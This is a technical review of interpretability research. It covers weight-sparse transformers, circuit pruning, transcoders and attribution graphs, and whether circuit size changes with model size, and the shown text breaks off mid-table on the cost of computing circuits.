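The model starts out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero, or roughly four per neuron in the example above. Activations are also limited, but less strictly, and about a quarter can be nonzero at once.

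### Pruning a circuit to a fixed loss

A node in this study is a single neuron, a single channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. Because these nodes are much finer than attention heads and MLP layers, their counts can't be compared with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

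Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. The researchers find the circuit for a task in four steps:

1. They give every node a mask that is either on or off. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
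3. A search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15.
4. The researchers count the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

The task loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%. The main measure of circuit size is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks.

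Every circuit has to reach the same loss, so this rule sets a more even standard across models than requiring each circuit to keep 80% of its model's performance.

### A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. Python requires a string to close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote, which marks where the quote is. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, which records the type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head therefore attends from the end of the string to the opening quote and copies its type, and the model outputs the matching quote.

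The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the task uses 9. Gao and colleagues think someone could find such a circuit by following its connections, without starting from the task.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

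The simplified bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the string circuit, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers expect the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. A circuit with fewer edges can therefore take more work to find.

Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unnecessary nodes by hand. For the bracket circuit, the researchers also merged some redundant parts, so its count of 4 edges isn't the direct output of the pruning method.

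### How circuit size changes with width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues first compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

Some of this gap may come from how the method counts edges. It removes nodes and then counts every nonzero weight between those that remain. If 50 channels and 50 neurons remain in a dense model, they have 2,500 edges between them, even if most of those weights hardly affect the task. In a model where only 1 in 100 weights is nonzero, the same number of channels and neurons would have about 25 edges. The researchers say that pruning edges directly would be better, and doing so might narrow the gap.

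They then varied the width of the sparse models and the number of nonzero weights, with the number of layers fixed.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text, same model | Better | Usually larger |

The first row shows a trade-off between capability and circuit size. Greater width improves the trade-off, so a wider model can match a narrower one's pretraining loss with smaller circuits. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, increasing the width both lowers pretraining loss and shrinks the circuits.

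If a larger model was also trained on more text, its circuits might be larger because of the extra training and not its size. Comparisons among Pythia models avoid this problem because all of them were trained on the same text.

Another measure of interpretability only partly agrees with circuit size. The researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values to test whether the node could be described as on or off. This generally disrupted wider models less, and those models also had smaller circuits. But it also disrupted models less when they had more nonzero weights, which make circuits larger. The measurements were noisy, but they suggest that the model with the smallest circuits isn't always the easiest to describe.

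### Why a wider sparse model can have smaller circuits

Suppose a model has a million nonzero weights spread over 10,000 neurons, or 100 per neuron. Doubling the number of neurons without adding nonzero weights leaves 50 per neuron. A circuit with the same number of neurons would then tend to have fewer edges.

The neurons might also become more specialised. A neuron with few inputs can't combine many unrelated signals, and a wider model has enough neurons that separate functions don't have to share them. If two functions share a neuron, a circuit for one may need extra parts to cancel the effect of the other. Separating the functions would make those parts unnecessary.

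The improvement in pretraining loss has a simpler explanation. A wider model can reproduce anything the narrower one does by leaving its additional neurons unused, and it also has more places to put its nonzero weights. Recording which weights are nonzero takes roughly

L₀ · log N

bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights, including zeros. A larger N therefore gives training more possible wiring patterns to choose from, even when L₀ stays the same.

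In an ordinary model, each neuron has more weights as width increases. Yet the copying circuits in Pythia-410m and the wider Pythia-1.4b, which has the same number of layers and heads, were almost the same size at the same ACDC threshold. The comparison is rough because the edges in those circuits connect whole heads and MLP layers, but it gives no sign that width alone makes circuits smaller in ordinary training.

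Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction and doesn't penalise extra connections. A wide dense model may have room for compact circuits, but nothing in its training specifically favours them over circuits spread across many neurons. The scaling result for sparse models is therefore evidence about what a larger network can do when its connections are limited, and isn't a basis for predicting the size of circuits in an ordinary model.

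### Why the trend is hard to test in large models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips couldn't eliminate this difference entirely, so they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

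They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Their training text is Python code, partly chosen to be simple and repetitive, and each task has only two possible answers. For more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Nobody knows whether circuits would keep shrinking with width in a model that could do much harder tasks.

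### Does the pruned circuit match the model's own computation?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense models, using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, pronoun matching and a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits in sparse models don't come entirely from the way Gao and colleagues count edges.

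However, the pruning method can also find circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori invented a task in which a sentence should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this meaningless rule, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

The simplified IOI task shows how a small circuit can be wrong. The right pronoun matches the gender of the first name in the sentence, but the prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

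These experiments set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Using zero usually gave much smaller circuits. With average values, pronoun matching needed about 100 nodes. Drori suggests that the larger circuits may be more faithful, so the experiments don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are equally unreliable.

Layer normalisation also affects circuit size. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller in magnitude, so normalisation amplifies the few signals that remain. Holding the scaling factors at their values in the full model prevented this and made the circuits much larger. On IOI, it also made the circuits generalise better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024. If the pruning method behaves differently at different widths, it could account for part of an apparent trend in circuit size.

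### Explaining one weight at a time

Sparse models can also be tested without choosing a task, by checking whether each weight has an understandable purpose across all text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "before a number".

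They scored each rule with

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else. A good rule has high recovery and low inverse, and it can't apply to more than half of the text. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its score averaged at least 0.75 on ten new samples of text and it stood out clearly from noise.

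| Model | Nonzero weights that are robustly interpretable |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The two Drori models share an architecture and training text, so the gap between them is the best evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights fail the test. The study doesn't compare sparse models of different widths, so it can't show whether their weights become easier to explain as the models grow.

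### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model and connected the two with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other. They placed a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer.

Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps in the other direction. The bridges are trained to translate accurately. They are also trained so that when the early layers of one model pass their translated output to the later layers of the other, the predictions are nearly the same as those of the dense model alone.

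The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quote. They changed this channel to indicate a single quote and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

A second test changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

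The bridges recovered directions in the dense model that control two specific choices. This does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse model, or how many parts the dense model's circuit has, because the sparse model could reach the same intermediate result through fewer connections.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a second model by approximating a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. They use the intermediate values between A and B as nodes. They applied this method to one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. At matched accuracy, the circuits generally needed fewer edges than those from competing methods. But one matrix contains only a small part of a task's circuit, so these edge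 counts don't give the size of the whole circuit in any of the larger models.

### Sparse attention in existing models

Researchers can also add sparsity to a model that has already been trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention in GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed:

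A_ij ~ Bernoulli( σ(q_i · k_j) )

Here q_i is the query of the token that receives information, k_j is the key of the token that supplies it, and σ turns how well they match into a probability that the gate is open. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the pretraining loss close to its original value. After this training, GPT-2 small used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

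The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads or links that explained 90% of the logit difference on each task. Across both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 61 heads to 9.

Draye and colleagues measured how training with few connections affects circuit size in two models of different sizes, but the results can't be compared directly. They tested GPT-2 small on short IOI sentences and Greater-Than, and OLMo-7B on much longer IOI passages and a code documentation task. Longer prompts have more token pairs, and so more possible links. The models also come from different families and received different kinds of further training. Running both on the same short prompts would remove the difference in prompt length.

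The additional training also reorganised the models' computation rather than just trimming the original circuits. In GPT-2 small, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after this training. The size of a sparse circuit therefore can't be used to estimate the minimum size of the original.

### Other models designed to be interpretable

A limit on active neurons can produce small circuits even when the weights are dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the MLP width and the number of neurons that can be active at once. They summarised the effect on the validation loss, which is the prediction loss on new text, as

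Loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per residual channel and K is the number of active neurons in each layer. According to this fit, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about as much as making the layer 2.3 times as wide lowers it. Greater width can therefore pay for more sparsity, as it does in Gao and colleagues' models.

Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits from only one of the 35 models, which has 8,192 neurons per layer and allows 8 to be active at a time. Of 15 additional prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the right word, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains the model's output on a single prompt, and the neuron counts leave out attention heads.

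In a much larger project, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer of named concepts between the transformer and its output. They trained such models over a thousandfold range of computation, as well as an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. They report that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale, and that it makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output.

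These measurements cover the concepts a model uses just before it answers. The transformer underneath still has dense connections, and Madsen and colleagues' measures don't count the parts it needs to compute each concept. A larger model could base its answers on clearer concepts but use a bigger circuit to compute those concepts.

Studying circuit size would take less work with the 35 story models, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all of them. The models share the same training text, data order and random seed. Extracting circuits for the same prompts at every width, with the number of active neurons fixed, would show whether circuits also shrink as width increases when the limit is on activations instead of weights.

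## Can circuits built from learned features be compared across model sizes?

Researchers can't yet compare feature circuits across model sizes in a way that isolates the effect of size. The nodes of these circuits are learned features instead of attention heads and MLP layers. The features come from a second network, called a feature dictionary, that researchers train on the model's activations, so the number of nodes depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Two published dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, have the same total number of features, but different numbers are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that, in the layer it measured, one has 47 features active per token and the other has 154. Switching dictionaries could triple the size of a circuit even if the model stayed the same.

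### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Superposition makes single neurons awkward to use as circuit nodes. It arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A feature dictionary is meant to separate these features.

The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. As Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe it, the autoencoder converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, with one number per feature, and then rebuilds h from z:

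z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine what each feature responds to, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what it adds to the rebuilt vector. The function σ sets weak responses to zero, and the two b terms are constants. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty grows with feature activity, so training leaves most entries of z at zero for any given token. The weight α sets the balance between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features.

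A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation. This makes transcoders convenient for studying circuits, because a researcher can replace an MLP layer with one and trace a signal from feature to feature.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. A signal that several layers reinforce may then need only one node, whereas separate transcoders for each layer might need several. Circuit size therefore also depends on the type of transcoder.

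### How an attribution graph is built

A circuit method such as Edge Pruning needs one mask for every possible edge, which is impractical when the nodes are features. Two layers with 163,840 features each have about 27 billion possible edges between them. Attribution graphs avoid most of these edges by including only the features that are active on one prompt.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has four steps:

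1. **Replace the MLP layers.** Transcoders take the place of the MLP layers. At each layer and token, an error node supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, so the model's output on this prompt stays exactly the same.
2. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** The researchers fix where each head attends, and the factors that normalisation divides by, at their values from the real run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
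3. **Compute direct effects.** The edge from node s to node t has the value a_s · w_(s→t), where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection. An activation of 4 and a strength of 0.5 give an edge of 2.
4. **Prune.** The researchers calculate each node's total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. They keep the fewest nodes whose influence adds up to a chosen share of the total, then do the same for edges.

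Ameisen and colleagues report that about a hundred features are active per token and that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Their default pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. These figures are for the method in general, not a comparison between the 18-layer model and Haiku.

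Freezing attention also leaves part of the mechanism out of the graph. The edges show what information a head moved between tokens but not why it attended there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) finds that when Qwen-3 models complete a rhyming couplet, features that mark the end of the first line help the model look back to find the rhyme. Reversing and amplifying these features on couplets the models had originally rhymed reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% in every model except the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. An attribution graph can miss this role because the features act through attention.

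### One mechanism with 20 nodes or 60

Suppose a model answers a question using five concepts, each active at four tokens. A feature counts as a separate node at every token where it is active. If dictionary A has one feature per concept, the graph has 5 × 4 = 20 nodes.

Dictionary B is wider and splits each concept into three narrower features. If all three are active whenever the concept is present, the graph has 60 nodes instead of 20. The number of edges can grow even faster, because one edge between two concepts can become as many as nine. Pruning doesn't remove the difference. If the nodes in each graph have equal influence, keeping 80% of the total influence leaves 16 nodes under A and 48 under B.

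Splitting doesn't always enlarge a graph. Dictionary B might instead divide "profession" into medical, legal and financial professions. A prompt about accountants would activate only the financial feature, so its graph would still have 20 nodes. The extra features would appear only when researchers combined graphs from many prompts into one circuit for the task.

Shi and colleagues list feature splitting among the documented failures of dictionaries, and note that an autoencoder can score well while splitting a feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that feature splitting doesn't appear by default in their own transcoders, but they find that several features can correspond to one neuron. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with about 262,000 features, most neurons with a matching feature had a few, with a median of two. Usually one feature covers the neuron's positive activations and another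 covers its negative ones, though some features are near copies.

Counting features instead of neurons can also make a circuit smaller. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", one of its layers activates three neurons that each have several meanings. The transcoder has features for "red" itself, which combine two to four neurons. A step that takes three nodes in a graph of neurons could therefore take one in a graph of features.

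The Qwen-3 dictionaries often represent the rhyme "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Another dictionary might have a single feature for the whole sound. Neither feature count would be wrong, but a difference in circuit size between two models could come entirely from how their dictionaries divide the sound.

### The number of features active per token

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for every Qwen-3 model they traced, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the number of active features two thirds of the way through four of these models and found that it differs widely, so equal width may not make the models comparable.

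The next table multiplies their figures by the number of layers to estimate how many feature nodes a 20-token prompt could produce. The totals are rough because the measured layer may not be typical.

| Model | Layers | Active features per token in one layer | Estimated features active on 20 tokens | Share that fits under a cap of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 28 | 19 | 10,640 | 70% |
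| Qwen-3 4B | 36 | 35 | 25,200 | 30% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 36 | 44 | 31,680 | 24% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 40 | 56 | 44,800 | 17% |

The estimated total grows 4.2-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest. Depth accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the number of active features per token for a factor of 2.9. The increase in active features might reflect richer computation in the larger model, but it might also come from how the transcoders were trained, because the sparsity penalty influences how many features stay active.

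The last column matters because Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features before pruning. If these estimates are about right, all four models would reach that limit on a 20-token prompt, so their unpruned graphs would have the same number of features regardless of what the models were computing. On a 10-token prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's graph would have about 5,300 features, while the other three would still reach the limit.

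Fractional size is no better, because the denominator is the number of features in the dictionary, which researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features for Haiku. A graph of 300 features would be 0.1% of the smallest dictionary and 0.001% of the largest.

### Why equal width can favour the smaller model

A fixed number of features has to cover a larger MLP layer in a larger model. Each MLP layer has 6,144 neurons in Qwen-3 1.7B and 17,408 in Qwen-3 14B. With 163,840 features per layer, the smaller model has about 27 features per neuron and the larger has about 9.

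Shabalin and Piotrowski measured one consequence in Gemma 3. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. Each transcoder has about 262,000 features, regardless of model size. Two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features make up 5.9% of the total in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Larger models have more neurons, so more of the fixed number of features track single neurons, and fewer are left to represent the combinations of neurons that a transcoder is supposed to reveal.

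A larger model may therefore need a wider dictionary for equally good coverage. But many of the features that a wider dictionary adds depend on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Features found with both seeds | Share of all activations from those features |
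|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide only roughly doubles the number of features that recur. In the widest dictionary, more than 86% of activations come from features that have no close match in the other run.

The result depends on how the transcoder is trained. The table covers transcoders that keep exactly 64 features active per token. In another type of transcoder, 67,000 of about 262,000 features recurred, and many of those did not match a neuron. Circuit size may be stable even if features are not, since the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b stayed about the same size between extractions while most of their edges changed. To test whether this holds for features, researchers would need to build graphs for the same prompts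 with both dictionaries.

### How replacement error can shrink a graph

Replacement error is the part of the model's computation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Error nodes add this part back to make the arithmetic exact, but they don't show how it was computed. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a circuit can't be traced back past them.

Suppose feature A activates feature B, and B produces the answer. With a good dictionary, both appear in the graph. If the dictionary has no feature for B, an error node supplies B's contribution instead. Feature A then has no path to the answer, so pruning may remove it too. The poorer dictionary gives a graph with fewer features, even though the model's mechanism is the same. Error nodes may also count toward the pruning target. If the target is 80% of total influence and error nodes carry 50%, features need to supply only 30 percentage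 points.

Qwen-3 shows signs of this in Chinese, where a noun often needs a measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun, but usually none for the specific measure word. They replaced one sentence's noun features with those from another sentence to test whether the model would switch measure words. The success rate rose from 20% to 52% as models grew.

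The researchers repeated the test with all other features frozen, so that the noun features could only act directly. The effects were about half as large. The rest of the effect must pass through later computation, including parts that the transcoders appear to miss. Counting the features in the graph would therefore leave out some of the mechanism.

A similar doubt arises in a counting task, where models complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Features for the answers 1, 2 and 3 are more common than features for larger numbers, but Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the models lack features for the larger numbers or the transcoders fail to find them.

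Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features.

The replacement score is the stricter of the two. Suppose a signal runs from the prompt to feature A, then to feature B, then to the output, and errors supply 20% of the input to both A and B. Each feature is 80% explained, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the output traces back to the prompt. With ten such steps, only 11% would. If larger models use longer chains of features, their graphs could have lower replacement scores even with equally good transcoders at every layer.

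A tougher test removes the error nodes and runs the transcoders alone. In this test, the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues avoided trivial cases by choosing prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers can compound because later layers receive slightly wrong inputs. Error nodes prevent this compounding in an attribution graph, but they are calculated for only one prompt. The original model and its replacement can therefore match exactly on that prompt and still respond differently when a researcher changes a feature.

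### Better reconstruction can mean a worse replacement

Giving each model a dictionary with the same reconstruction error wouldn't make the dictionaries equally good, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results show why. They compared transcoders with a much simpler method that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer (typically 32 to 128) and sets the rest to zero.

They measured reconstruction with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average output. To measure the effect of replacing the model's MLP layers, they used the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the replacement.

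Without any correction, the simplified layers in Gemma 3 4B did badly on both measures, with an FVU above 1. Training a linear map to adjust each layer's output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained much higher. Adding more terms to the correction improved the FVU but didn't change the KL divergence. The neurons were also the better replacement in other models.

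A transcoder can reproduce more of an MLP layer's output and still predict the model's next token less well. Some of what it captures seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. If researchers matched two models' dictionaries by fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), one circuit might include many features for these unimportant details while the other had few.

Attribution graphs give a third ranking of learned features and neurons. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published set of dictionaries, has higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 nodes are active per token, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the replacement score a measure of reconstruction because the error nodes keep every layer's output exact while researchers compute the score.

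One advantage of using neurons to compare model sizes is that they come with the model, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary width. Many feature graphs also contain neurons labeled as features. In the last third of the layers, these neuron features make up at least 40% of graph nodes for every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested except one, where the figure was about 38%. However, neurons can miss narrow features. For word pairs such as "social security", the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right pair 76% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons.

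In two small models, the more a cross-layer feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation. A cross-layer graph may therefore be smaller partly because it includes shortcuts that the model doesn't use.

### Prompts, targets and pruning

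Longer prompts have more tokens at which a feature can be active, so their graphs have more possible nodes. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on standard benchmarks. The average prompt had 54 tokens on a test of following instructions and 12,374 on a test of longer tasks for AI agents. The 4-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, so these averages give about 1,900 layer-and-token positions on the first test and 445,000 on the second.

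Tan and colleagues used a whole hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and token) as each node, because finer graphs were often infeasible on long prompts. They also removed nodes whose relevance fell below a fixed threshold instead of keeping a share of the total. They used these graphs to trace how errors arise in models of different sizes, but a count of their nodes would mean something different from a count of learned features.

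A graph's size also depends on what it is built to explain. Tan and colleagues explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one, so anything that raises both tokens' scores equally cancels out. Hanna and Ameisen explain the model's most likely next tokens, including enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. A graph might need only one output node when a single token has most of the probability, and ten when the probability is spread across many tokens. Each extra output node can bring more features into the graph.

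Pruning can affect circuit size more than any of these choices. Hanna and Ameisen keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98%. Suppose the most influential node has half the total influence and each later node has half as much as the one before. Keeping 80% then takes three nodes, and keeping 95% takes five. With 100 equally influential nodes, the same targets take 80 and 95 nodes. The same pruning threshold can therefore give very different circuit sizes depending on how evenly influence is spread, which is partly determined by the dictionary.

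### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen come closest to comparing feature circuits across the sizes of one family, though they studied planning and did not report total graph sizes. In their simplest task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" before "accountant", the model has to anticipate the noun. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

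The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or responded mainly to text containing that noun. They found the following pattern on prompts that needed "an".

| Model | Planning features when the answer is right | Planning features when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | No right answers | Few |
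| Qwen-3 4B and 8B | Many | Clearly fewer |
| Qwen-3 14B | Many | Many, though slightly fewer |

The increase with model size is weak evidence that the circuit grows. The transcoder for the 14-billion-parameter model has about three times as many active features per token as the one for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it would probably have more active features of almost any kind. The smaller models also fail the task, so their graphs don't describe a working mechanism.

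Comparisons within one model avoid both problems and give better evidence that the features matter. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had more planning features active when they answered correctly, and the dictionary was the same for right and wrong answers. When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

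The planning features carried only a small part of the total influence on the output. Much of the rest probably went through features that promote articles in general rather than "a" or "an" specifically. A full graph could therefore grow or shrink without the planning mechanism changing, so comparing only the features that distinguish the two articles would be more informative.

Hanna and Ameisen also point out that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a much more capable model. This supports the idea that a mechanism can keep its form across model sizes and families. But similar diagrams don't imply similar node counts, because researchers often merge related features into one labelled group before drawing the diagram. A single box can stand for one feature in one model and twenty in another.

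Earlier feature circuits provide similarly limited evidence about scale. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoders in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The two models come from different families and have different dictionaries, so comparing their circuits wouldn't isolate the effect of model size.

### Designing a fair comparison

The Gemma 3 family is a better starting point than Qwen-3 because one set of Gemma Scope transcoders has about 262,000 features per layer at each of four model sizes, and the number active per token barely changes between sizes.

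| Model | Layers | Neurons per MLP layer | Active features per token in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 41 |

This would remove most of the difference in active features that complicates the Qwen-3 results, but the dictionaries still wouldn't be equally good, because the same number of features has to cover three times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

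A controlled study would use a task that all four models perform equally well, with the same prompts and the same two candidate answers. It would keep the type of transcoder and the pruning share fixed and remove the cap on the number of features. It would also need several dictionaries per model, with different widths and sparsity levels, to compare models at equal replacement quality. Matching models on KL divergence, measured with the error nodes removed, would be more informative than matching them on reconstruction error.

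For each graph, the study would report the number of features and the share of influence that comes from error nodes. If a larger model had fewer features but a larger share of influence from error nodes, its mechanism might not be smaller. Training each dictionary with at least two seeds would show how much the feature count varies by chance.

The researchers could then repeat the comparison with neurons as nodes, keeping the most active ones in each layer. If the larger model's graph had more nodes at every level of replacement quality, whether the nodes were features or neurons, the dictionary would be unlikely to explain the growth.

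## Can circuit-size trends predict the work of interpreting frontier models?

Circuit-size trends can't yet predict how much work it would take to interpret a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The best available trend comes from five circuits for one copying task in small models, and reasonable ways of extending it give estimates that differ several-fold.

Circuit size also affects only part of the work. Researchers have to compute a circuit, work out what its parts do, and repeat this for every behaviour that matters. If computing one circuit costs c, reading it costs r, and there are N behaviours, the total is roughly

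work = F + N · (c + r)

where F covers one-off costs such as training feature dictionaries. A larger circuit mainly raises r. The computing cost depends more on the size of the whole model, and N depends on what the model can do.

### The cost of computing a circuit

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU and removing about 96.6% of the edges each time. The gradient method was EAP, the predecessor of EAP-IG.

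| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 400 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
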